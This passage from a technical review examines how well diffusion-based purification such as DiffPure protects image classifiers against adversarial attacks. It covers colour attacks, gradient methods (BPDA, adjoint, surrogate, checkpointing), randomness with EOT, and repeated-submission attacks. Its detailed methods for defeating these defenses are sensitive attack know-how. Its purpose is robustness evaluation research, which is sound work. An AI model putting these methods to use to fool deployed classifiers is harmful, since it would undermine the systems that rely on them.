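| None | 11.4% | 19.9% | 31.8% | 57.7% |
| JPEG | 17.4% | 26.9% | 42.1% | 62.6% |
| NRP | 16.8% | 27.6% | 43.6% | 66.2% |
| ComDefend | 28.2% | 38.0% | 65.8% | 73.5% |
| Greyscale conversion | 26.7% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 37.9% |

The defenses themselves again cause part of the increase. After the same correction, Natural Color Fool succeeds on 52% of images with no defense, 55% with JPEG, 59% with NRP and 63% with ComDefend. In a test on 1,000 images, the JPEG increase could be chance, but the ComDefend increase is too large for that. ColorFool's corrected rate more than doubles under ComDefend, from 23% to 52%. ReColorAdv's stays between 10% and 14% throughout. It keeps its colour changes within a fairly small range, so it does much less damage even without a defense.

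Yuan and colleagues examined a photograph of a great egret after defenses had processed it. The attacker's colours remained, but JPEG and NRP had blurred the feathers, and ComDefend had covered the picture with a repeating pattern. A classifier can still use the feathers to recognise an oddly coloured egret, but it has little left to rely on once a defense damages those too. DiffPure could easily have the same effect, because it redraws fine detail and leaves broad areas of colour mostly unchanged. This explanation also accounts for why ViT-H handled altered colours well until purification changed the detail.

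Greyscale conversion had the opposite effect. It cut Natural Color Fool's corrected rate to 15% and ColorFool's to 6%, and was the only defense here that helped against these two attacks. However, it more than doubled VGG-19's error rate on unaltered images, and an attacker who expected the conversion could change lightness instead of hue.

### Changes to the spectrum

The frequency study mentioned above seems to contradict this. Purification worked very well in it, even though the distortion fell mainly on middle and low frequencies for two of the three networks tested, ViT-B and Swin-B. The amplitude attack reduced Swin-B's accuracy to zero on three samples of 512 images each, and purification at t* = 0.15 raised it to 77.34%, compared with 78.81% for purified clean images. By the formula above, the attack still succeeded on about 2% of the images that Swin-B would otherwise have classified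 correctly, compared with 2% for ViT-B and 4% for ResNet-50.

The likely reason is that the attack in this study makes only faint changes. It maximises the classifier's error but heavily penalises the squared difference between the attacked image and the original. The study's illustrations magnify the changes 20 times to make them visible. As with Lp-bounded noise, any smooth part that survives purification is probably too weak to mislead a classifier alone. Natural Color Fool does not penalise the difference from the original image.

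Purifying with less noise removed less of the attack. In a single sample of 512 images, ResNet-50 correctly classified 65.63% after an amplitude attack and purification at t* = 0.1, compared with 73.05% of purified clean images. The attack's corrected success rate was therefore about 10%, although the difference is fewer than 40 images.

### Generated images and human checks

The correction doesn't apply to the attacks that generate a new image. An ImageNet classifier may misclassify a generated image simply because the diffusion model drew the object badly or in an unusual setting. The right baseline would be the error rates before and after purification on images generated without an attack, but Collins and colleagues report neither.

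That baseline could be high. In a small test of 50 images, Collins and colleagues reduced the classifier's influence on NatADiff so much that ResNet-50 misclassified only 38% of the results. The other eight networks, whose gradients the attack didn't use, still misclassified 33% on average. Some of these errors probably come from the prompt that mixes the two classes, but they show that a classifier can get a third of the images wrong even when the attack barely targets it.

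With adversarial classifier guidance toward a random target class, the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 falls from 99.6% to 35.0% after purification. On the other networks it stays near a third with or without DiffPure. Collins and colleagues observe that this guidance changes the generated image very little, so it amounts to a faint perturbation. DiffPure may have removed nearly all of it, and the generated images might have caused the remaining errors even without the guidance.

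NatADiff withstands purification better. When it targets a similar class, 71.3% of its images still fool ResNet-50 after purification. But these attacks often turn one breed of dog into another, a small change that a denoiser can easily get wrong.

An image that has actually become an example of the attacker's class isn't adversarial, so people need to check what the images show. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 NatADiff images each and asked whether they saw the true class, the attacker's class or neither. The participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the attacker's class in 7% and neither in 2%, so the classifier may have been right to reject the original label in up to 9% of cases. The check covers only 148 classes that untrained people recognise easily, which leaves out most of the cases where a mix-up would be hard to spot.

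An attack's success rate can easily mislead if nobody checks what the images show. When Collins and colleagues raised the strength of NatADiff's mixed prompt from 0.2 to 0.5, its average success rate without purification rose from 56.8% to 69.5%. However, some of the images made at 0.5 contained both objects, and in others the wrong object had completely replaced the right one, so the researchers kept the strength at 0.2.

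The human check covered only NatADiff images, and only before purification. A similar check would be almost as important for ACA, which can alter the content of a photograph. Recolouring is less likely to change the true class because it leaves shapes in place. Purification could also change the class, for instance by redrawing a blurred animal as a different species. A human check of the purified images would distinguish such changes from attacks that survived purification.

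### A purifier designed for unrestricted attacks

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, say that their defense counters unrestricted attacks as well as faint noise. They reason that both kinds of adversarial example lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so small changes to the pixels can push them back across it. As evidence, they report that converting AutoAttack images to whole-number pixel values and applying the classifier's usual rescaling is enough to make about 38% of them stop working.

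The defense by Dai and colleagues first blurs the image. On ImageNet, it replaces each pixel with the average of its 14 neighbours in a 3-by-5 window, and on CIFAR-10 it averages 2-by-2 blocks. ResShift, a diffusion model trained to sharpen poor images, then restores the detail in 15 steps. In a second version, they train ResShift further to undo this particular blur, using PGD and AutoAttack images as examples of what to avoid.

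For unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10 they used AdvDiff, which two of them, Dai and Xiao, had helped to design. They compared their defense with DiffPure and three other diffusion purifiers:

| Purifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 95.42% | 21.56% |
| MimicDiffusion (Song et al.) | 96.21% | 23.23% |
| Gradual noise schedule (Lee et al.) | 95.29% | 24.94% |
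| Guided diffusion (Wang et al.) | 95.86% | 26.68% |
| Blur and ResShift | 96.80% | 33.97% |
| Blur and ResShift, further trained | 96.92% | 37.66% |

Dai and colleagues' best version clearly beats the others, but more than 62% of the attacked images are still misclassified. After correcting for errors on clean images, the attack success rate is 61% against this version and 77% against DiffPure. "Counters" is too strong a word for that result. Even these figures may flatter the defence, since Dai and colleagues describe adaptive attacks only for faint perturbations, and AdvDiff probably targeted only the classifier.

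DiffPure does far worse here than in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, where ResNet-50 still misclassified 35% to 42% of the purified images made with the same kind of guidance. The two groups used different image sizes, classifiers and diffusion models, and either set of images may include some whose true class had changed. In the human check of AdvDiff that Collins and colleagues cite, 10% of the handwritten digits tested had lost their original class.

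The design offers little protection against recolouring. Averaging neighbouring pixels leaves an evenly coloured area unchanged, and ResShift uses the blurred image as its guide at every step, so a wall the attacker has recoloured green should stay green. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the blur may not work on unrestricted examples, which contain no added perturbation to smooth away, and they rely on ResShift for these. All the unrestricted attacks they test use diffusion models, and none simply changes colours, as ColorFool and Natural Color Fool do.

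## Why do gradients taken through a purifier mislead an attacker?

An attacker who wants to optimise an image through a purifier needs the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image before purification. For DiffPure that gradient is hard to compute, and a wrong one makes the attack fail, so the defense looks stronger than it is. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found better ways to compute it, and DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 71% to about 46%, although the defense hadn't changed. All these tests used Lp-bounded attacks.

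### The memory problem

At t* = 0.1, DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps. Write L for the classifier's error and J_k for the Jacobian of step k, the matrix of how strongly each output value of that step responds to each input value. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs is

∂L/∂x_a = √α(t*) · J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J₁₀₀ᵀ · ∂L/∂x̂(0)

Software computes this product from right to left, one step at a time, using the intermediate results from the network's layers at that step. Ordinary backpropagation keeps all of these results in memory from the forward run, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory on CIFAR-10, and they used at most ten on ImageNet.

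Computing time is also a problem. Lee and Kim's attack is PGD with 200 updates, each of which averages the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier (expectation over transformation, or EOT). With 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network for a single image. They needed almost ten days on one A100 processor for an experiment with only 30 passes per purification.

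### BPDA: treating the purifier as if it did nothing

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids computing the product. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, computes the gradient of the error at the purified image, and applies it to the attacked image as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged, which replaces the purifier's Jacobian with the identity matrix. The attacker doesn't have to store the diffusion network's intermediate results, but still has to run the purifier at every update.

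In the Gaussian model, purification at t* = 0.1 keeps about 8% of a change in fine detail and 99.9% of a flat tint. BPDA computes gradients as if both passed through unchanged, so the attacker can waste much of a small perturbation budget on fine noise that the purifier removes. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, about 35 percentage points more than with a better gradient.

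BPDA works much better against simple filters than against diffusion purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared what different purifiers do to an unattacked image in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression barely changed it, while diffusion purifiers visibly changed its structure. They conclude that the identity function is a poor stand-in for a diffusion purifier.

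The maps are only indirect evidence, because the accuracy of BPDA's gradient depends on how the purifier's output responds to a small change in the input, not on how much the output differs from the input. If a purifier added the same pattern to every image, its output would differ from its input, but BPDA's gradient would be exactly right.

A transfer experiment in the same study supports the conclusion more directly. Wang and colleagues computed attacks through a shortened diffusion purifier with an L∞ budget of 4/255, then tested the images on ResNet-50 behind other purifiers. With BPDA's gradient, 77.6% of the images fooled the classifier behind a mean filter, but only 15.8% fooled it behind DiffPure. With gradients taken through the shortened purifier, the figures were 94.2% and 63.6%. Both attacks used the same shortened purifier, budget and number of updates, so the gradient is the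 likely cause of the difference. Without any attack, DiffPure caused errors on 4.8% of the same photographs.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to compute the full gradient when they tested DiffPure. The gradient through a stochastic differential equation itself obeys a differential equation. The attacker starts from the purified image and the gradient there, then solves for both together from time 0 back up to t*, reusing the noise of the original run in reverse order. Because the solver reconstructs each intermediate image along the way, memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps.

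The reconstruction introduces the error because a solver with finite steps doesn't retrace its path exactly. It therefore evaluates the Jacobians at slightly wrong images, and these errors can build up over 100 steps. The method also approximates the gradient of an ideal continuous process, whereas the defense runs in discrete steps. Nie and colleagues state that the result closely matches the true gradient if the solver's numerical error is small. They checked this on their one-number image, where the score is a straight line, but the score that a trained network computes for photographs is far more irregular.

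Lee and Kim tested the adjoint method on a variant of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising and takes only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under PGD with EOT, the variant's robust accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact gradients. Since the defense and the attack were otherwise the same, about half of the apparent robustness came from the adjoint method's inaccurate gradients.

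They found a smaller error of the same kind in SODEF, a non-diffusion defense that also contains a differential equation. When measured with adjoint gradients, SODEF's robust accuracy was 57.76%, higher than the 53.69% of its underlying classifier alone. With exact gradients, it was 49.28%, lower than the classifier alone.

### The surrogate process

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim used this to build a surrogate process, a shortened purifier that fits in memory. They computed exact gradients through it and attacked the full 100-step defense with the resulting images.

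The gradient is therefore correct for a slightly different purifier, and the attack weakens as this surrogate diverges from the actual purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% with a 20-step surrogate, 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four. Even the four-step surrogate made the attack stronger than the adjoint method did, since the same PGD attack with adjoint gradients left accuracy at 74.38%.

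Such rough substitutes work because different denoising procedures respond to an attack in similar ways. DDPM, the sampler closest to DiffPure's, adds new noise after each step, while DDIM, a faster alternative, doesn't. When Lee and Kim attacked a DDPM purifier at t* = 0.1 using gradients from a DDIM purifier, robust accuracy was 46.68%, compared with 44.77% when the gradients also came from DDPM. The shortened purifier of Wang and colleagues used DDIM with only three steps, and their attack took 2.3 minutes per image, about the same as BPDA's 2.2.

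### Recomputing each step

The most accurate approach is gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by computing some results twice. The attacker runs the whole purifier once and saves only the images between steps. One hundred CIFAR-10 images take up about 1.2 megabytes. Then, working backward from the last step, the attacker reruns the network on each step's saved image to recompute the intermediate results, multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian and frees the memory.

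*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) applied this idea to diffusion purifiers under the name segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, whereas the older approach of storing everything couldn't reach 30 on the same type of processor. The method needs one extra forward pass per step, which adds roughly a third to the computation if a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one.

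Apart from rounding, this gives the exact gradient of the run that took place. But if a segment covers several steps, the second pass has to reuse the random noise from the first, or the gradient will belong to a different run.

An exact gradient can also mislead an attacker. It is a product of 100 Jacobians, each from a network with tens of layers, so it may vanish or explode. Kang and colleagues therefore gave the attack a second objective, the deviated-reconstruction loss, which increases with the difference between the image at a denoising step and the image at the same noise level during noising. Because this loss acts directly on intermediate steps, its gradient passes through fewer layers, and it disrupts the denoising even where the classifier's gradient is weak.

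### How DiffPure's score fell

Kang and colleagues changed the gradient and the objective together, so their results left open whether exact gradients alone would have been enough. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested plain PGD with EOT and checkpointed gradients. The table lists the main measurements on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, in order. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are smaller and larger versions of the same type of classifier.

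| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38% | not reported |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 20-step surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% | 66.06% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 20-step surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Segment-wise | DiffAttack | 46.88% | 45.31% |
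| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Checkpointed | PGD with EOT | not reported | 45.83% |

The 2022 test used AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method, and these two weaknesses reinforced each other. Switching to PGD alone didn't strengthen the attack, and better gradients alone lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Making both changes lowered it by almost 24 points. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack isn't ideal for defenses with random output.

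The agreement between the last two rows is partly luck. Every robust accuracy Kang and colleagues report for their attack on DiffPure is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests they tested 64 or perhaps 128 images. With 64 images, the sampling error is about 6 points. Li and colleagues ran their attack three times on 512 images. Doubling the random runs per update gave a robust accuracy of 45.64%, and doubling the updates gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind probably wouldn't lower it much. Exact gradients also seem to be enough without the deviated-reconstruction loss.

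The lowest well-supported figure for DiffPure as Nie and colleagues designed it is therefore about 46%, if each attacked image gets a single random purification. The defense is even weaker with the DDIM sampler, for which Li and colleagues measured 41% to 42%.

DiffPure may be less robust than earlier tests suggested. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute its reputation partly to inaccurate gradients in those tests and partly to the practice of purifying each attacked image only once. *DiffBreak* concludes that diffusion purification collapses once a test accounts for randomness and for attackers who resubmit an image. It also argues on theoretical grounds that a gradient attack in effect targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier and steers the diffusion model's output towards an adversarial distribution. If so, the purifier is another network to attack,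 and training it on natural photographs does not guarantee what it produces under attack.

The new figures put DiffPure below adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points higher than adversarial training's on CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's comparison on WRN-28-10, the best adversarially trained classifier had 66.01% accuracy under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure. Purification retained an advantage against attacks that weren't used to train the classifiers. Li and colleagues tested classifiers adversarially trained only on L∞ attacks, and the one most robust to those attacks had 8.48% accuracy under an L1 attack and 28.98% under an L2 attack. DiffPure with five DDIM steps had 44.3% and 60.8%.

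### Guidance towards the input

Better gradients also reversed two beliefs about how to improve a purifier. GDMP, the guided purifier of Jinyi Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the 2026 study), runs four rounds of noising and denoising. During denoising, it pulls the image towards a noised copy of the input to preserve the subject. Its robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA, but fell to 24.06% when Lee and Kim computed gradients through a surrogate process with six denoising steps per round.

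They then tried two versions of the pull. One minimises the mean squared difference between pixels, and the other uses SSIM, a similarity score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

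SSIM makes the purifier nearly useless against an attacker with good gradients. A developer who looked only at the first two columns of results would still choose it, because it gains 6 points on clean images and seems to lose almost nothing under attack. This weakness probably has the same cause as in NADD, where a pull towards the received image rebuilt the perturbation if it lasted to the end. Li and colleagues found much the same with exact gradients and a larger classifier, where GDMP kept 22.07%.

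This casts some doubt on newer purifiers that also draw on the received image, such as FreqPure. Its reported gain on CIFAR-10 was measured with AutoAttack, which can overstate a diffusion purifier's robustness by 17 points even with good gradients. FreqPure may do better than GDMP because it restores only part of the image, but an AutoAttack score isn't enough to show whether it does.

### Purifying before a robust classifier

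Nie and colleagues reported that an adversarially trained classifier was more robust with purification than alone, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. In their tests, one adversarially trained classifier had 69.03% accuracy under attack without a purifier, 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. Another, trained with a method called TRADES, went from 55.32% to 54.02% and then to 51.52%, though the first of those two drops is too small to mean much.

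Both the defense and the attack used only five denoising steps in this test, so the gradients could be exact, but a longer purifier might have done slightly better. Lee and Kim don't explain the loss. The classifier may already resist small perturbations, so the purifier has little left to remove while its noise still destroys useful detail. The purifier also gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

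### Why purification seldom restores the original

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that purification returns an image to its clean version, as is often claimed, using a map that needs no gradients. They purified an image ten times and averaged the results. Then, for each of five noise patterns, they added random noise of 16 steps up or down to every pixel value, purified and averaged again. A location counted as purified if its output never moved by more than 2 steps from the first average. It counted as smooth if its output always moved by more than 2 steps and in the same direction, even though the added noise had gone both up and down. All other locations counted as sensitive, meaning an attacker could still influence them.

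Diffusion purifiers produced many smooth locations and fewer purified ones. Wang and colleagues infer that purification mostly redirects a perturbation and rarely reverses it. A denoiser that flattens fine grain whenever the input looks noisy would do this because any noise pattern would shift a given pixel in the same direction.

Random variation might explain some of the smooth locations in this result. All five comparisons use the same first average, so an error in it shifts all five in the same direction. If a pixel varies by 10 steps from run to run, an average of ten runs still varies by about 3, which is more than the threshold of 2. The noise was independent at every pixel, so the maps can't show how a purifier responds to a tint.

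The transfer results don't have this weakness. An attack computed through a three-step imitation of DiffPure fooled the classifier behind the real DiffPure on 63.6% of images, which wouldn't have happened if DiffPure reliably returned each image to its original.

### High scores against the Square attack

The Square attack needs no gradients, so a broken gradient doesn't affect it. It repeatedly changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error. A high score against this attack may suggest that a defense is robust without confirming it.

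Kang and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 82.81% under the Square attack and 46.88% under their own attack. The gap is similar for Lee and Kim's purifier, which applies eight rounds of purification with gradually increasing noise. Its accuracy was 90.16% without an attack, 89.38% under the Square attack and 55.82% under PGD with EOT.

An adversarial example may exist even if a random search fails to find one. The attack has to search over 3,072 pixel values, and the purifier's random output hides the small improvements that would guide it. Random search and gradient attacks can even rank two defenses in opposite order. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Li and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 92.15% accuracy under the Square attack, a random search, while the best adversarially trained classifier kept 67.23%. Lee and Kim tested the same dataset with gradients,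 in a somewhat different setup, and measured 34.30% for DiffPure and up to 60.90% for adversarial training.

Researchers also use black-box attacks to detect gradient obfuscation, where a defense gives attackers useless gradients without being robust. If an attack without gradients beats one with gradients, the gradients are probably wrong. DiffPure passed this check in 2022 because its robust accuracy was lower under adjoint gradients (70.64%) than under the Square attack (82.81%), but the adjoint figure was about 24 points too high.

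Li and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more realistic threat, and their results suggest that DiffPure protects well against an attacker who can only query it. But an attacker who knows more may not need access to the purifier. Wang and colleagues attacked DiffPure through a substitute system without querying it, although the substitute used the same ResNet-50 classifier as the target.

### From small perturbations to colours and attributes

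A colour attack usually has far fewer free values than an image has pixels. Call them θ. They might be a hue shift and a saturation shift, or the entries of a colour map. The attacker's gradient is then

∂L/∂θ = (∂x_a/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_a

The last factor is the same gradient through the purifier as before, so checkpointing still works for any differentiable recolouring or attribute edit, and the adjoint method still introduces errors. A semantic attack that fails with adjoint gradients is therefore only weak evidence that the purifier is robust.

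BPDA could mislead an attacker less for colour changes than for noise, because its identity approximation is nearly correct for a flat tint in the Gaussian model. The approximation still ignores how the denoiser redraws fine detail under the new colours, which may also affect the label. Nobody appears to have compared BPDA with exact gradients on a colour attack.

Random search is more informative when θ contains few free values. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack has only two, so a grid of 36 hues and ten saturations covers most of its range with 360 settings per image. If none of them fools the purified classifier, even over repeated runs, the system resists that attack. A failed search doesn't establish resistance to Natural Color Fool or to the face edits by Qiu and colleagues, because those attacks have many more values to set.

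The finding about guidance probably applies at least as strongly to semantic attacks, since guidance towards the received image also restores the attacker's colours, as the designs of NADD and FreqPure suggest. The result for adversarially trained classifiers is harder to apply to semantic attacks. Purification lowered these classifiers' accuracy because they were already robust, whereas hue shifts defeated such a classifier almost completely even without a purifier.

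## How does the purifier's randomness distort its measured robustness?

Because the purifier is random, two runs on the same attacked image can produce different labels, and even an exact gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Both effects can inflate a robustness score, because the noise weakens the attack and testers often score each attacked image on a single run. Some of the protection is real, but researchers disagree about how much.

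### Averaging noisy gradients

At t* = 0.1, DiffPure draws noise 101 times, once before denoising and once in each of the 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, that is about 310,000 random numbers per image. The DDIM sampler draws noise only once, before denoising.

Write ω for all the random numbers in one run and P(x_a, ω) for the purified image. An attacker who can't predict ω tries to raise the classifier's average error over all possible draws. EOT estimates the gradient of that average from H independent runs:

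g_H = (1/H) · Σₕ ∂L(F(P(x_a, ωₕ)), y) / ∂x_a

where y is the correct label and the sum runs from h = 1 to H. If a single run's gradient has standard deviation σ for some pixel value, the estimate has a random error of σ/√H, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

An L∞ attack usually needs only the sign of each gradient value. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is a fifth of σ. A single run gives the right sign 58% of the time, averaging five runs raises this to 67%, and averaging twenty raises it to 81%. An attack that takes many small steps with new draws each time can tolerate some wrong signs, because the errors partly cancel across steps.

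Nie and colleagues increased H until DiffPure's robust accuracy stopped falling, which happened at 5 runs for the L∞ attack and 20 for StAdv. H made almost no difference to the L2 attack. They used 20 runs throughout. But averaging removes only random error, and their adjoint gradients also had systematic errors, so the levelling-off doesn't show that the attack was strong. The StAdv result also matters for semantic attacks, because StAdv makes smooth changes, as most recolourings do, and it needed more runs than the attacks that add faint noise.

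Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, repeated the test with exact gradients on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked DiffPure and two versions with a smaller diffusion network, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Purifier | No attack | 20 updates, H = 1 | 20 updates, H = 10 | 200 updates, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% | 48.93% |
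| Smaller network, DDPM | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% | 41.02% |
| Smaller network, DDIM | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% | 36.23% (ten denoising steps) |

DiffPure scores 20 points lower under the strongest of the three attacks than under the weakest, although all three use exact gradients. DDIM's score drops almost as much as DDPM's when H rises from 1 to 10, so the initial noise alone is enough to mislead an attacker who doesn't average over it.

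### Random and deterministic denoising

Nie and colleagues considered randomness one of DiffPure's strengths. They compared its usual random sampler with a deterministic one that adds no noise during denoising. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 70.64% with the random sampler and 39.86% with the deterministic one, although the deterministic sampler was slightly better on unattacked images (90.79% against 89.02%).

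Later tests mostly support the view that the random sampler is about as easy to fool as the deterministic one, and that the 31-point gap arose because the random sampler was harder to attack with the gradients available in 2022. With exact gradients, the gap shrinks to about 5 points in tests by both Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. The random sampler's score fell by about 25 points, while the deterministic sampler's stayed about the same as in 2022. (One sentence in Liu and colleagues' text reverses the two samplers, but their table is clear.)

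A third sampler in the 2022 comparison also suggests that randomness alone isn't enough for robustness. It uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves the image along the score for clean images and adds a little noise each time, without the large initial dose of noise. Despite this randomness, its robust accuracy was only 38.54%. Nie and colleagues suspect that a score meant for clean images works poorly on perturbed ones.

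Several groups have tried adding more randomness. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the noise at each denoising step is new. The sampler is DDIM when none of the noise is new, and when all of it is, each step adds fresh noise to the current estimate of the clean image. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily with the share of new noise, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of stronger protection. But accuracy would also rise if new noise only made the gradients harder to estimate. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would have to raise H at each noise share until accuracy stopped falling.

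Liu and colleagues added a random correction step to DiffPure's sampler, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. Nie and colleagues drew t* at random from a narrow range around 0.1. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with t* fixed, 72.14% when it varied by up to 0.015 either way, and 69.21% when it varied by up to 0.025. These differences are too small to distinguish from the variation between their runs.

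### Attacks that know the random draws

Liu and colleagues measured how much DiffPure-style purification depends on unpredictability by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. The final test then used the same numbers. They ran four versions of the attack on the DDPM purifier:

| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
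| The noise in every denoising step | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

An attacker who knows all the noise fools the purifier on about 80% of the images it would otherwise get right, compared with 45% for an attacker who knows none of it. The initial noise and the later noise can partly substitute for each other. When the attacker learns the initial noise, the defender loses only 2 points if the later noise stays secret, but 18 points if the attacker already knows it. DDIM has only the initial noise and loses nearly all its robustness when the attacker knows that noise.

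So for most images and most draws, some small perturbation survives purification. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier is poor at removing perturbations and that most of its robustness comes from randomness. They also found that the classifier's error rises steeply in the direction chosen with known noise, but much less steeply in the direction chosen by EOT. In an adversarially trained classifier, the error tends to rise slowly in every direction.

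The protection may still be real, because a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for another, and perhaps no single perturbation works for most of them. Liu and colleagues tested this with 128 fixed noise settings, all known to the attacker. When they took one gradient step averaged over all of them, the error rose only moderately, far less than when the attacker targeted a single known setting. This supports the view that randomness protects, but one gradient step is a weak attack, and they measured the rise in error, not how many labels changed.

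A real attacker could learn the draws if the random number generator used a predictable seed. A defender can prevent that with unpredictable seeds, so the 16.80% is mainly useful as a measure of how well the purifier works without relying on the attacker's ignorance of the draws. Liu and colleagues tried to improve this by training the diffusion model further on perturbations that mislead a classifier. Accuracy rose with both known and unknown draws. Under the strongest attack with unknown draws, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%.

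### The cost of a stable classifier

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, questions whether randomness can protect a classifier and still let it work well. They study defenses that randomly transform an image before classification, and find that most don't have enough randomness to withstand even standard PGD. They also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance, the extent to which the classifier's answer stays the same across random transformations.

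A simple example shows why there might be such a trade-off. Let the margin be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that a positive margin means a correct label. Suppose a clean image has a margin of 2, an attack lowers it by 3, and the purifier's noise adds a normally distributed random amount with mean zero to the margin.

| Standard deviation of the added amount | Clean image correct | Attacked image correct |
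|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% of runs | 2% of runs |
| 2 | 84% of runs | 31% of runs |

The attack lowers the margin equally in both rows. The noisier system does better under attack only because its random noise sometimes reverses the attack's effect, and the same noise causes more mistakes on clean images. Training the classifier to ignore the noise restores clean accuracy but eliminates these chance corrections.

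In Liu and colleagues' summary of how the argument applies to diffusion purification, the initial noise makes the system less invariant and so more robust, and the denoiser then restores the invariance and undermines the robustness. They object that this account lacks experimental support, and their own results fit it only partly. The extra correction step did trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. But ordinary DiffPure labels about nine in ten clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its labels must be fairly stable on clean images, and keeping the draws secret still made a difference of 30 points to the DDPM purifier. A purifier can label clean images consistently across draws and still be vulnerable in different directions on different draws. The example above can't reproduce this because its attack works equally well on every draw.

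Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), concluded from a series of broken defenses that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it. According to Gao's slides, random defenses still make black-box attacks harder, which agrees with DiffPure's high scores against the Square attack.

### One run, repeated submissions or a vote

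For an attacked image, let p be the share of purification runs that end in the correct label. Single-run accuracy is the average of p over all images, and it measures how often the system is right if each attacked image arrives once.

An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one success. If the system labels each submission correctly with independent probability p, it labels all N correctly with probability p^N. For p = 0.9 and N = 10, this is about 35%, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

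The defender can instead purify each submission several times and take a majority vote, which increases computation in proportion to the number of runs. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. Over 11 runs, an image with p = 0.6 gets a correct majority 75% of the time, and one with p = 0.4 only 25% of the time. If the wrong votes are split between several classes, the correct class can also win with less than half the votes. In the noisier row of the margin example, a vote over 11 runs would raise clean accuracy from 84% to over 99% and cut accuracy under attack from 31% to 9%.

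Single-run accuracy doesn't determine either of the other scores. In these three invented sets of attacked images it is always 46%, about the level that the best attacks leave DiffPure:

| Attacked images | Single run | Correct on all ten submissions | Majority of 11 runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% always correct, the rest never | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Half correct in 90% of runs, half in 2% | 46% | 17% | 50% |
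| All correct in 46% of runs | 46% | 0.04% | 39% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that single-run scoring understates the risk from resubmission. They also criticise EOT because averaging over all runs can cancel useful gradients. For example, if making a pixel brighter fools the classifier on half the draws and making it darker fools it on the other half, the two gradients average to zero. EOT then finds no direction, although either change would succeed in half of all runs. *DiffHammer* concentrates on the most vulnerable purification runs and checks each attacked image over several runs during the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues report that it outperforms other attacks and becomes effective within 10 to 30 updates. If vulnerable directions differ between draws, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest, resubmission could exploit them because every submission gives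 the attacker a new draw. The collapse that Kassis and colleagues report under resubmission is consistent with this.

A defender might compute the random seed from the image, so that resubmitting the same file always gets the same answer. An attacker who knows the rule would then know all the draws. If the rule includes a secret key, the attacker can still get a new draw by changing one pixel value by a single step.

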